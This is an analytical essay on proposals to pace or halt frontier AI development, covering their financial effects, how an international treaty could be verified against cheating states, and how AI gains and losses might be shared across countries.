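Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, thinks a 14-day wait for each generation of AI is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level after it starts improving itself. Six 14-day waits total 84 days. With the wait that Amodei wants in law, the total would be 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

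Those totals are too high, because a developer can keep using its previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research 20% faster, 90 days of work with the old one equals 75 days with the new one, so the developer loses only 15 days. If it would make research ten times faster, the loss is 81 days.

The rule would therefore have the greatest effect when AI was improving itself fastest. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). When AI was improving at ordinary speeds, the rule would slow development very little, which makes it easy for companies to accept but a poor substitute for the halt Häggström wants. It would also depend on research being labelled honestly, since research on training a more obedient model can also make the model more capable.

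### What a slowdown would do to investment

A treaty would affect companies that have already committed large sums. In July the investment bank Jefferies found that the four largest hyperscalers planned to spend 92% of their expected operating cash flow on construction and equipment, according to NDTV Profit's *Memory Over Big Tech*. They had also issued $169 billion of bonds so far in 2026, compared with $83 billion in all of 2025.

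Khaleej Times' *Big investors hunt for tomorrow's AI winners as capex angst fades* (2026) cites a Reuters analysis projecting that hyperscalers' yearly cash flow will rise by about $340 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their yearly investment will rise by $534 billion. New data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to start earning revenue. If a treaty took effect tomorrow, many would still be half-built, and their owners would have loans to repay but no customers for them.

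The investor Steve Eisman, known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks the whole stock market now depends on the hyperscalers' AI spending. He warns in Barchart's *Steve Eisman Says Cutting AI Capex Would Sink the Market* that the market could fall sharply if they cut back. If investment returned to its 2025 level, suppliers would lose $534 billion of expected orders a year by 2027. That is a little under half a percent of world output, not counting any fall in share prices.

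A long delay would lower share prices more than a short one. If investors want a return of 8% a year, a $100 profit that arrives ten years late is worth 54% less to them today. The table applies this calculation to profits that depend on superintelligence. The 30-year halt is an illustration, since Scher and colleagues set no date.

| Proposal | Delay | Fall in the value of those profits | Effect on data centres |
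|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing | 1–2 years | 7–14% | Construction continues |
| Plan A | 10 years | 54% | Construction continues, but owners may wait longer for returns |
| Halt by Scher and colleagues | 30 years | 90% | Owners can run existing models but not train large new ones |

Nobody knows how much of today's share prices depends on expectations of superintelligence. Under a halt, developers would also lose the profits they expected from ordinary improvements. Data centres built for training could run existing models instead. But if they all did so at once, the price of computing would fall while their owners still owed the same interest and rent. Losses would spread through lenders and funds much as they would if users had found AI disappointing.

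If investors believed the treaty had prevented a catastrophe, markets would fall less, but probably not much less. An investor who expected a 10% chance of losing everything, and thought a delay would remove it, would accept a delay of up to about 16 months at an 8% rate of return, though a parent might accept a far longer one. Governments therefore can't expect investors to welcome a long halt, even if they agree that superintelligence is dangerous.

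A treaty could cause damage before it took effect. Investors would sell as soon as they thought the negotiations might succeed, and developers would hurry to finish large training runs before the deadline. Delaying the negotiations could increase the damage, because companies would borrow and build more in the meantime.

Governments could reduce the damage by letting companies finish data centres that were under construction, giving notice of each new limit and preparing central banks to lend. They could also compensate some owners, as Germany did in 2021 when it agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion for losses from its early exit from nuclear energy. AI companies' losses would be far larger, and full compensation would encourage them to build data centres they expected a treaty to close. Paying only for projects that began before negotiations would avoid this.

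Plan A would be easiest on chipmakers and builders because it lets computing power grow. It would also leave more debt and more chips in place if governments later decided they needed a full halt.

### Why some firms might gain

*An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports the opposite view from a Wall Street veteran, who thinks limits on growth could be "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". In July, some investors were already preparing for slower growth in hyperscaler spending (Masoni, 2026, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*).

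The Reuters figures show how this could work. On current plans, hyperscalers would have $194 billion less left over after investment in 2027 than in 2025. If they instead held investment at its 2025 level, they would have $170 billion more left over than in 2025, even if their cash flow grew by only half as much as expected. The money would help them repay their debts while customers learned to use existing models. In mid-2025, fewer than one in ten US firms used AI to produce goods or services, so adoption had plenty of room to catch up.

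A treaty that slows development might give developers more time to earn back the cost of each model. In a hypothetical case, a model costs $10 billion to train and earns $8 billion a year until a better one replaces it. The developer loses $2 billion if the model is replaced after one year, but makes a profit of $14 billion if a slowdown keeps it in use for three.

But this only works if rivals can't offer something equally good. A pause gives slower companies time to catch up with the leader, and they may then compete on price until the extra profit disappears. That would benefit customers but hurt lenders who had counted on high prices. A gradual slowdown is much easier on suppliers than a sudden halt, so the argument supports pacing better than it supports the draft by Scher and colleagues.

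Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning Amodei's account of the delay made headlines. An index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence that investors like slowdowns. A six-week delay at one company is also too small to show how markets would react to a treaty.

### The main objections

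Slowing AI development could delay new medicines and economic growth. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He explains his concern about delays by citing his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, each year of delay would mean about 6 million preventable deaths.

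With 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. A 30-year halt would have to reduce it by more than 2.25 points. Someone who takes the 10% estimate seriously could easily believe that it would, but anyone who thinks alignment research needs more powerful models to make progress might expect a halt to achieve almost nothing. The case for a long halt therefore depends more on whether the extra time would make AI safer than on how many lives AI could save.

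The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would reduce the loss by letting people continue using existing models and develop specialised AI. A hospital could keep its present tools, and researchers could train a model within the treaty's limits to design drugs. Neither could use better general models, so the treaty would still delay some discoveries.

A treaty to slow development could give an advantage to those who cheat. Freedom Bunker reports that, according to Amodei, leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company or country that slowed down alone could soon lose its lead. While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released four frontier models in about a month.

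Scher and colleagues say every country would have to join the treaty or face pressure from the coalition behind it. They accept that the United States would give up its technological lead. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants to keep that lead and supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. His approach would win support in Washington more easily, but it gives China much less reason to sign, because China would be agreeing to stay behind. Neither approach works unless each side can detect the other's secret projects in time.

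Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that regulation would protect the biggest companies, because those with large legal teams would write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also asks who would control a regulator with the power to shut AI down. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, let US states pass stricter laws, and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A waiting period might help rivals, because it delays the company with the best new model.

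The objection that a halt would protect current leaders from competition is stronger against the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would leave existing models in use while forbidding anyone to train new ones on the same scale. Companies that already had a large model could keep selling it, while newcomers could not legally build an equivalent. Unless governments capped prices or made the owners license their models to competitors, the halt would turn the current leaders into something close to a cartel.

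Scher and colleagues address the related fear of authoritarian government. They admit that states could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but think the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence under the control of one to ten people. This comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is near, but if it isn't, the new powers would be the more immediate danger.

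Superintelligence may not be near, in which case a halt would give up years of useful progress to prevent something nobody could yet build. Scher and colleagues reply that no one can predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that more chips spread around the world with every year of waiting, making a later treaty harder to enforce. Uncertainty is a good reason to prepare, but it does not justify their proposed limit, which would forbid training on the scale of models that millions of people have used without disaster.

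The employees' request suits this uncertainty better. Governments could locate large stocks of chips and practise inspections now, then agree on what evidence would trigger a pause. These preparations would cost little if AI progress stalled. If it sped up, governments would not have to devise a way to stop it in a few months.

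## Whether such an agreement could be verified and would last

A government that stops training better models takes a risk, because its rival may carry on in secret. It needs a way to detect this and enough time to respond. Nobody can yet reliably verify what the chips in a data centre are computing, and every chip installed during a pause would make a secret project faster.

### What inspectors would have to check

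*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country uses its declared chips as it claims, and that it has no hidden ones. Ruling out hidden chips is harder because it means proving a negative, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists among the main challenges.

Even perfect checks would show only that a country had kept the rules. If a model trained within the limits turned out to be dangerous, both countries could comply and still face a disaster.

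### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Officials could record each chip at the factory, follow it to an approved data centre and investigate if it didn't arrive. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 methods by readiness and thinks such a registry needs engineering work but no new science.

A chip could also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded question and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a basic prototype on Nvidia's H100 chips and says Nvidia is developing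 its own version. A US bill to require location checks on exported chips passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

Chips already in use are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI located the buildings housing just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

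Countries would declare most of their chips when they joined. In their podcast summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI computing takes place in large data centres that countries could declare. But with 20 million chips in total, the remaining 1% would still leave 200,000 chips outside those data centres.

The table shows how quickly the signs of a hidden data centre weaken as it gets smaller. The last column gives the time each data centre would need to reach the limit of 10^24 operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed.

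| H100 chips | Power | What might reveal it | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment too large for an ordinary building of its size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, as it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months |

Satellites can reliably detect only the largest data centers, so a cluster of 1,000 chips could stay hidden and break the draft treaty's limit in a month. The same cluster would need eight years to reach 10^26 operations. A cap near today's frontier would therefore be much easier to police than a halt.

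The evidence on satellites comes from one small test, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a government might be able to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A government could also divide a training run among several small data centres, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out.

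### Checking what the chips do

At a declared site, inspectors can count the chips and, if necessary, have the power cut off. It is harder to tell whether working chips are training a new model or running an existing one. During training, many chips usually calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter outside the chips can detect the rhythm of AI training in a datacentre's power use, even when the operator claims to be running only finished models. The test caught most disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise escaped detection about one time in seven over a day, but it needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

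Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so inspectors could compare it with what the operator declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for this, so far only as a schematic design.

Inspectors could also repeat part of a training run. The developer would save copies of the model as training progressed. An inspector would start from one copy, repeat the declared training and check whether the result matched the next copy. Both countries would have to trust the computers used to repeat the training, and nobody has yet shown that the method is secure and efficient enough for a treaty.

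A meter built into each chip could count its operations directly. H100 chips already have counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an operator could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

The next table combines Ansari's ratings with Baker and colleagues' assessment of network taps and methods that rely on people.

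| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Available now | Site inspections, cloud companies' records, rough power monitoring, whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence |
| Needs engineering | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Secure on-chip meters, network taps for inspection, repeated training runs, remote off-switches |
| Only a concept | Chips that start a training run only when several governments approve |

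Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful because countries could combine six largely independent layers: features inside chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, the six together would have an 88% chance. The three layers that rely on people, which are closest to ready, would have a 66% chance. But the layers could fail together, because a small, loyal team that produced no whistleblowers would probably also lie well in interviews.

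### Why research is harder to check than chips

A treaty that limited only training would weaken as researchers found ways to do more with less computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that could help enforce a ban on such research.

A ban on research would be hard to verify, mainly because developing new ideas takes so little equipment. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Under the draft treaty, anyone could keep up to 16 without monitoring, so a small team could do a good deal of banned research on legal hardware. The ban is also hard to define, because the same experiment might improve a specialised system or a general one.

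Putting the research to use is harder to hide than the research itself. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need big clusters. Inspectors could check training on those clusters for methods that nobody knew before the ban. A secret team might still invent a better method, but could use it only on hidden chips.

Few people have the skills for this research, and Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, it would take more than 40 years, instead of a little over four, for better methods to cut the computation needed for a 10^24-operation model to below the draft treaty's monitoring limit.

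That calculation fails if AI can do the research itself. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any human experts, and copies of an AI model are unlikely to report their owner. A treaty would be easier to enforce if countries signed it before AI could do this research.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies have the best chance of finding secret projects. Governments could offer informants money and give asylum to their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. To monitor known developers, Scher prefers software that scans their code and reports only violations, though inspectors would need to be sure it had checked all the code. He also warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression.

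### How long a country has to respond

Detecting a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower kept going, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. It gets 81% of its early progress from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

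In another scenario, both countries agree to pause for 36 months but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 can therefore do its own research four times as fast as one that starts cheating immediately. The gap between the two countries' AI models is the same, but the follower can close it in 5.74 months, about half the time it would need if it started immediately. The time doesn't fall by three-quarters because copying does not speed up in Gan's model.

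The leader's response window is the follower's catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart. Gan's main example assumes that the leader can restart immediately and that the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats.

### The two conditions for an agreement

**Monitoring must deter cheating.** In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond, but only 1 if the rival finds out in time and resumes racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%, because its expected payoff (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1) is then about 2.5, the same as for pausing.

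If monitoring would detect a violation at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of detection within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To reach 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Halving the window therefore doubles the required detection rate.

**Monitoring must cost less than each country gains.** Each country gains 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing. Monitoring costs each of them 27*m*, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27 = 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

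| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring would cost more than the 1.5 each country gains, so countries would rather race.

Even before that date, a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of getting away with it. The agreement holds only because cheating would, on average, leave the country worse off. A government that insisted on a 90% chance of timely detection would need monitoring that cost about 5.2 at the start, more than three times what the government gains from the agreement.

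### How the date changes with the assumptions

| Change to Gan's main example | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | Until month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | Until month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Until month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Until month 10.9 |
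| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't start |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by breaking the agreement, and a window of 5.44 months is then enough. With cheaper monitoring, the date of 31.8 months only marks where the model stops applying, because after that the 36-month pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up.

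A country that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind relies on its own research rather than copying, and catches up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would shorten the necessary window to 3.45 months, so the two countries could at least begin an agreement. If their models were equally good, any secret progress would immediately put the country that made it ahead, so an agreement could work only if a small lead were not decisive.

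All these dates depend on scenario assumptions. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. The model assumes that there are no false alarms and that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that outperforms human experts in every field. If only that final result mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

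Even with enough monitoring to make an agreement work, racing also remains an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt. Each country will race if it expects the other to.

The threat to restart may not be credible either. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of danger, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would prefer to keep waiting, so no amount of monitoring would deter the rival. About six months of safety research would make the threat credible, but the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

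The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of these dates. In Gan's model, the window shrinks whenever a follower's research speeds up during the pause, regardless of how much each country values an agreement.

### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would pause development from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example. Extending his equations to month 59 gives a catch-up time of just over one month. Monitoring would then have to cost about a sixth of his baseline figure, and a leader that took a month to restart would have almost no time to detect a violation. The comparison is rough because Gan's pause begins with less capable AI than Plan A's.

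Plan A's public research could also narrow the gap between the two countries before the pause began, which would shorten the window in Gan's model. On the other hand, its monitoring may be cheap. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Gan's model does not measure costs in dollars, so nobody can say whether this is cheap enough.

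Plan A's supporters also argue that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. This is less reassuring during the pause, when the open projects aren't advancing. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that the plan's team members had different intuitions about covert projects and "continue to have substantial uncertainty".

### Why openness can be a threat

Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring requires but not what a country loses by letting a rival inspect it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the transparency that shows a country is complying can also threaten its security. For example, an inspector who counts a country's missiles also learns where they are, which would help a rival target them.

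If each country in Gan's example expected to lose 0.5 in secrets by opening its data centres, its gain from the agreement would fall from 1.5 to 1, and the necessary window would lengthen to 10.3 months. The agreement could then last just under six months instead of almost 19.

The United States and the Soviet Union first got round this problem by monitoring each other's weapons from a distance. Their SALT I agreements of 1972 relied on satellites and other intelligence, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. A satellite could count missile silos without revealing how the missiles worked. On-site inspections came only with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

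AI development is harder to monitor from outside, because only access to a data centre's chips, code or staff can show what it is training, and the code may be the most valuable secret there. An agreement that controlled only chips would reveal less than one that also restricted research.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than the early nuclear treaties by letting members request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever requested one. Inspectors under an AI treaty might be equally reluctant to accuse a great power, even if the treaty allowed it.

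Technology could reduce how much inspectors need to see. A sealed computer could check a developer's code and report only whether it broke the rules. But each country would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the computer. Ansari suggests aiming for equipment that shows signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, because no device will stop a determined state from opening it.

### What would lengthen the window

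The most direct remedy is to stop adding chips. If neither country's compute grew during the pause, the window in Gan's model would not shrink. It would also be longer than 12 months, because that figure is based on the follower's compute continuing to grow while it catches up. Plan A instead allows data centres to expand, which gives each government less time to respond.

Better security would also help, because much of the follower's progress comes from copying. Halving the rate of copying would lengthen the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while reducing the follower's own research speed by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. Plan A's openness would shorten it. But a follower that expects to lose has less reason to cooperate. If the leader expected to have 55% of the control after a race, instead of half, Gan's agreement would last only until month 10.8.

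A leader could save time by keeping staff and equipment ready to restart. Even a one-month delay brings the end of the agreement forward from month 18.9 to month 14.8. Violations also need to be detected faster as the pause goes on. Finding a secret project ten months after it began would be soon enough if it began on the first day, but too late if it began in month 12, when the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up.

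Cheaper monitoring, using on-chip meters, takes longer to arrange. On the slower estimate, the meters would become widespread eight years after chipmakers began developing them. To be widespread when Plan A's pause starts in 2035, they would have to be in development by 2027, two years before the plan expects the United States and China to reach an agreement.

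## Sharing the gains and covering the losses across borders

Suppose workers in a country earn 60% of its output and pay 30% of that in tax, while owners of capital earn the other 40% and pay 15%. Then AI takes over so much work that the workers' share halves. The table gives tax revenue as a percentage of output.

| | Tax on labour | Tax on capital | Total | Output growth needed to restore revenue |
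|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 18% | 6% | 24% | None |
| Labour share falls to 30%, local owners gain | 9% | 10.5% | 19.5% | 23% |
| Labour share falls to 30%, untaxed foreign owners gain | 9% | 6% | 15% | 60% |

If the people who gain from AI live in the country, its government can recover the lost revenue by raising the tax on capital from 15% to about 21%. If they live abroad and the government can't tax them, it would have to raise the tax on local owners of capital to 37.5%, and many of those owners would move their money elsewhere. A country without its own AI companies may therefore need outside help.

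Tax systems in the EU look much like this. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) puts the average tax there at 37% on labour and about 20% on capital. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5% of private-sector tasks and 2.5% of public-service tasks. Output grows by 12%, but the budget deficit rises by almost 1% of output if health care, education and other services grow with demand. If governments freeze those services at their present level, the deficit falls by 1.5% of output. But if foreigners supply all the new capital, the budget gets worse even with frozen services, because the owners spend their income abroad and pay no local consumption tax.

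These effects are smaller than in the example because the labour share falls by less than five percentage points. The model also leaves out any rise in unemployment. Poor countries may also miss much of the growth. In an opinion article in *Eurasia Review*, Georgieva, the head of the IMF, warned that AI may raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Legal basis |
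|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Developers with enormous profits | Anyone the clause names | A contract signed in advance |
| Compute tax | Owners of chips and data centres | The country where the data centre is | National law |
| Tax on AI use | Customers, through the seller | The country where the customer is | National law |
| Public shares | Existing shareholders, or taxpayers if the state buys | Citizens of the country that owns the fund | A gift, a purchase or a law |
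| Guaranteed access | Developers or their governments | Countries named in the agreement | Contract or treaty |
| Emergency lending | IMF members, until the borrower repays | Countries short of foreign currency | The IMF's founding treaty |

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposed that AI companies promise to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits to benefit humanity broadly. Companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits, when the promise would cost them little. According to *Democratising AI* (2023), joining would be voluntary, but a company that joined would be legally bound to pay.

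Suppose a developer pledges a fifth of any annual profit above 1% of world output, a threshold of about $1.2 trillion. If it made a profit of $2 trillion, it would owe $160 billion, compared with the roughly $210 billion that rich countries gave in aid in 2024. No company has come close to making $1.2 trillion in profit in a year. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of about $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The pledge might therefore pay nothing while the first workers were losing their jobs. It would never pay if competition kept every developer's profits below the threshold, even if AI had replaced most work.

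A windfall clause could also make developers less eager to race, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) argues with a simple model. If the winner of a race gets 100 and the loser nothing, the gap between winning and losing is 100. If the winner must give half to causes that both companies value equally, the gap falls to 50, and the companies are less tempted to cut corners on safety. The clause works less well if the loser dislikes how the money is spent, so there is good reason to let an independent body distribute it.

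OpenAI's history shows how hard such promises are to keep. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it removed the caps and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company instead. That may have been a fair exchange, because the shares already had a market value and returns above the cap might never have come. But people who had counted on the cap had no vote on the change. A clause would be harder to undo if it gave many recipients, including foreign governments, the right to sue, and if it covered any company to which the developer later moved its profits.

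### Taxes on computing and on AI use

A compute tax falls on chips or data centres. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, think it a poor choice while people do most of the consuming, because it discourages investment in useful equipment. They would save it for a later economy in which autonomous AI systems own much of the capital and consume resources themselves. A compute tax would also do little for most countries, because so much of the world's computing power is in the United States.

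A token tax is a charge on the text or other output that an AI model generates. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) favour collecting it at the point of sale, so that Kenya could tax a Kenyan customer even if the servers were in Texas. To stop sellers from under-reporting, auditors would first check token counts from outside and could later inspect the seller's own systems.

But a tax on AI use would replace only a small part of the lost tax on wages. An employee who earns $40,000 pays $12,000 in tax at 30%. If AI does the same job for $2,000, a 10% token tax raises $200. The other $38,000 becomes profit for the employer or lower prices for its customers, so the government has to tax profits or spending to reach it. Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes, and would apply token taxes only to final consumers, which would exempt this employer. Growiec, Prettner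 and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect token taxes to matter even less over time. They argue that once AI can do all essential work, hardware will be scarcer than software, and hardware owners will collect nearly all the income.

Governments could also tax rents, which are returns above the minimum investors need to invest. If investors would build a data centre for an 8% return and it earns 30%, a tax on the extra 22 points would not stop them building it. But a successful developer's 30% may have to make up for several failures, so it is hard to say how much of it is rent.

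Even when a profit is easy to measure, countries still have to settle which of them may tax it. In OECD-led talks in October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed to let governments tax part of the largest companies' profits according to where their customers were. The agreement would have helped countries without AI developers, but it never came into force.

A 15% minimum tax on large multinationals, agreed at the same time, did become law in dozens of countries and has made tax havens less attractive. But the extra tax normally goes to the country where a company books its profits or has its headquarters, so Kenya would get little from an American developer that sells to Kenyans from abroad. In January 2026, under American pressure, the participating countries agreed to exempt US-based groups from the rules that would have let other governments top up the tax on profits booked elsewhere.

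### Whether taxes drive investment away

Some AI taxes could still raise revenue if companies moved their servers abroad, as critics of these taxes say they would. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) modelled computing moving abroad until only a fifth remained at home. A levy on the value of AI used in the country raised about 3.7% of output, and a tax on profits sent abroad raised about 3.9%. A tax based on server location would have raised less as servers left. Very high rates raised less than a simple calculation would suggest, because AI suppliers cut back.

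The simulation gives a good reason to tax sales instead of servers. However, it assumes that tax officials can see how much AI a country uses. They may not be able to if a company buys AI as part of a software package from its own foreign subsidiary, at a price the subsidiary chose.

Retaliation may be a bigger obstacle to a tax than companies moving their servers to avoid it. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on digital services the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. A large group of countries that introduced the same tax together would be harder to punish, especially if it included the EU.

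### Public shares in AI companies

In April 2026 OpenAI called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American a stake in AI-driven growth (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). Altman later suggested that each leading US developer give 5% of its shares to such a fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). His model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. It is unclear whether other developers would agree (Finance.ua, *OpenAI може передати частину компанії у власність адміністрації Трампа*).

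Senator Bernie Sanders wants large AI companies to transfer a "significant portion" of their stock, according to Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund*. His proposed fund would pay dividends, support health care, education and housing, and give the public some influence over how the companies are run. The government could collect the shares through a tax that companies pay in stock, an idea that *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits to Bearer-Friend and Polcz.

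Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). A 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American. A fund that held this stake and paid out 4% of its value a year would give each American about $7 annually. If the shares rose tenfold, the annual payment would be about $70, still too little to replace a wage.

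Korinek and Lockwood see such holdings as insurance, because they pay most if AI transforms the economy and wage tax revenue falls. The holdings also avoid the long wait of a windfall clause, since the public would own the shares from the start. But Thubron reports that critics worry about the government being both shareholder and regulator. A government that owned part of every developer would lose money if it ordered a pause. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want insurance of their own against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

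None of these American funds would pay a Kenyan who lost a call-centre job to AI. Foreign governments can buy AI shares themselves, and a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest funding round, but most countries could not afford enough shares to replace their lost output. To replace the missing 9% of output in the opening example, a fund paying 4% a year would have to be worth 225% of output. Even if AI shares rose fivefold by the time the output was lost, the country would have to buy shares worth 45% of its output now. For Kenya, that is about $60 billion, or roughly five times its foreign-currency reserves.

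Growiec and colleagues describe Garman's alternative, in which companies contribute to a public fund according to their sales in the country. A developer could not avoid contributing by moving its headquarters. In principle, any country with enough customers could demand shares on the same basis, though it would face the same threats of retaliation as a country that taxed AI sales.

### Permits to build chips and robots

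The AI Futures Project's Plan A would cap the production of computing power and robots, auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues point out that this works much like a capital tax but is harder to evade, because companies pay before they build.

An agreement could extend this to countries without developers by giving each country permits in proportion to its population. Suppose the world allowed 10 million new AI chips a year and each permit sold for $5,000. Kenya, with 0.7% of the world's people, could sell 70,000 permits for $350 million, or about 0.25% of its output. That is far less than the losses in the opening example, but as AI became more valuable, the price of permits would rise and so would the payment.

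### Guaranteed access to models

Countries could also ask for AI itself instead of money. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* calls for "controlled cross-border flows" of computing power, algorithms and data. Its model is the technology-transfer rules in the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Those rules oblige rich countries to encourage their companies to share technology with the poorest countries, but they set no amounts, so it is hard to prove that a government has broken them.

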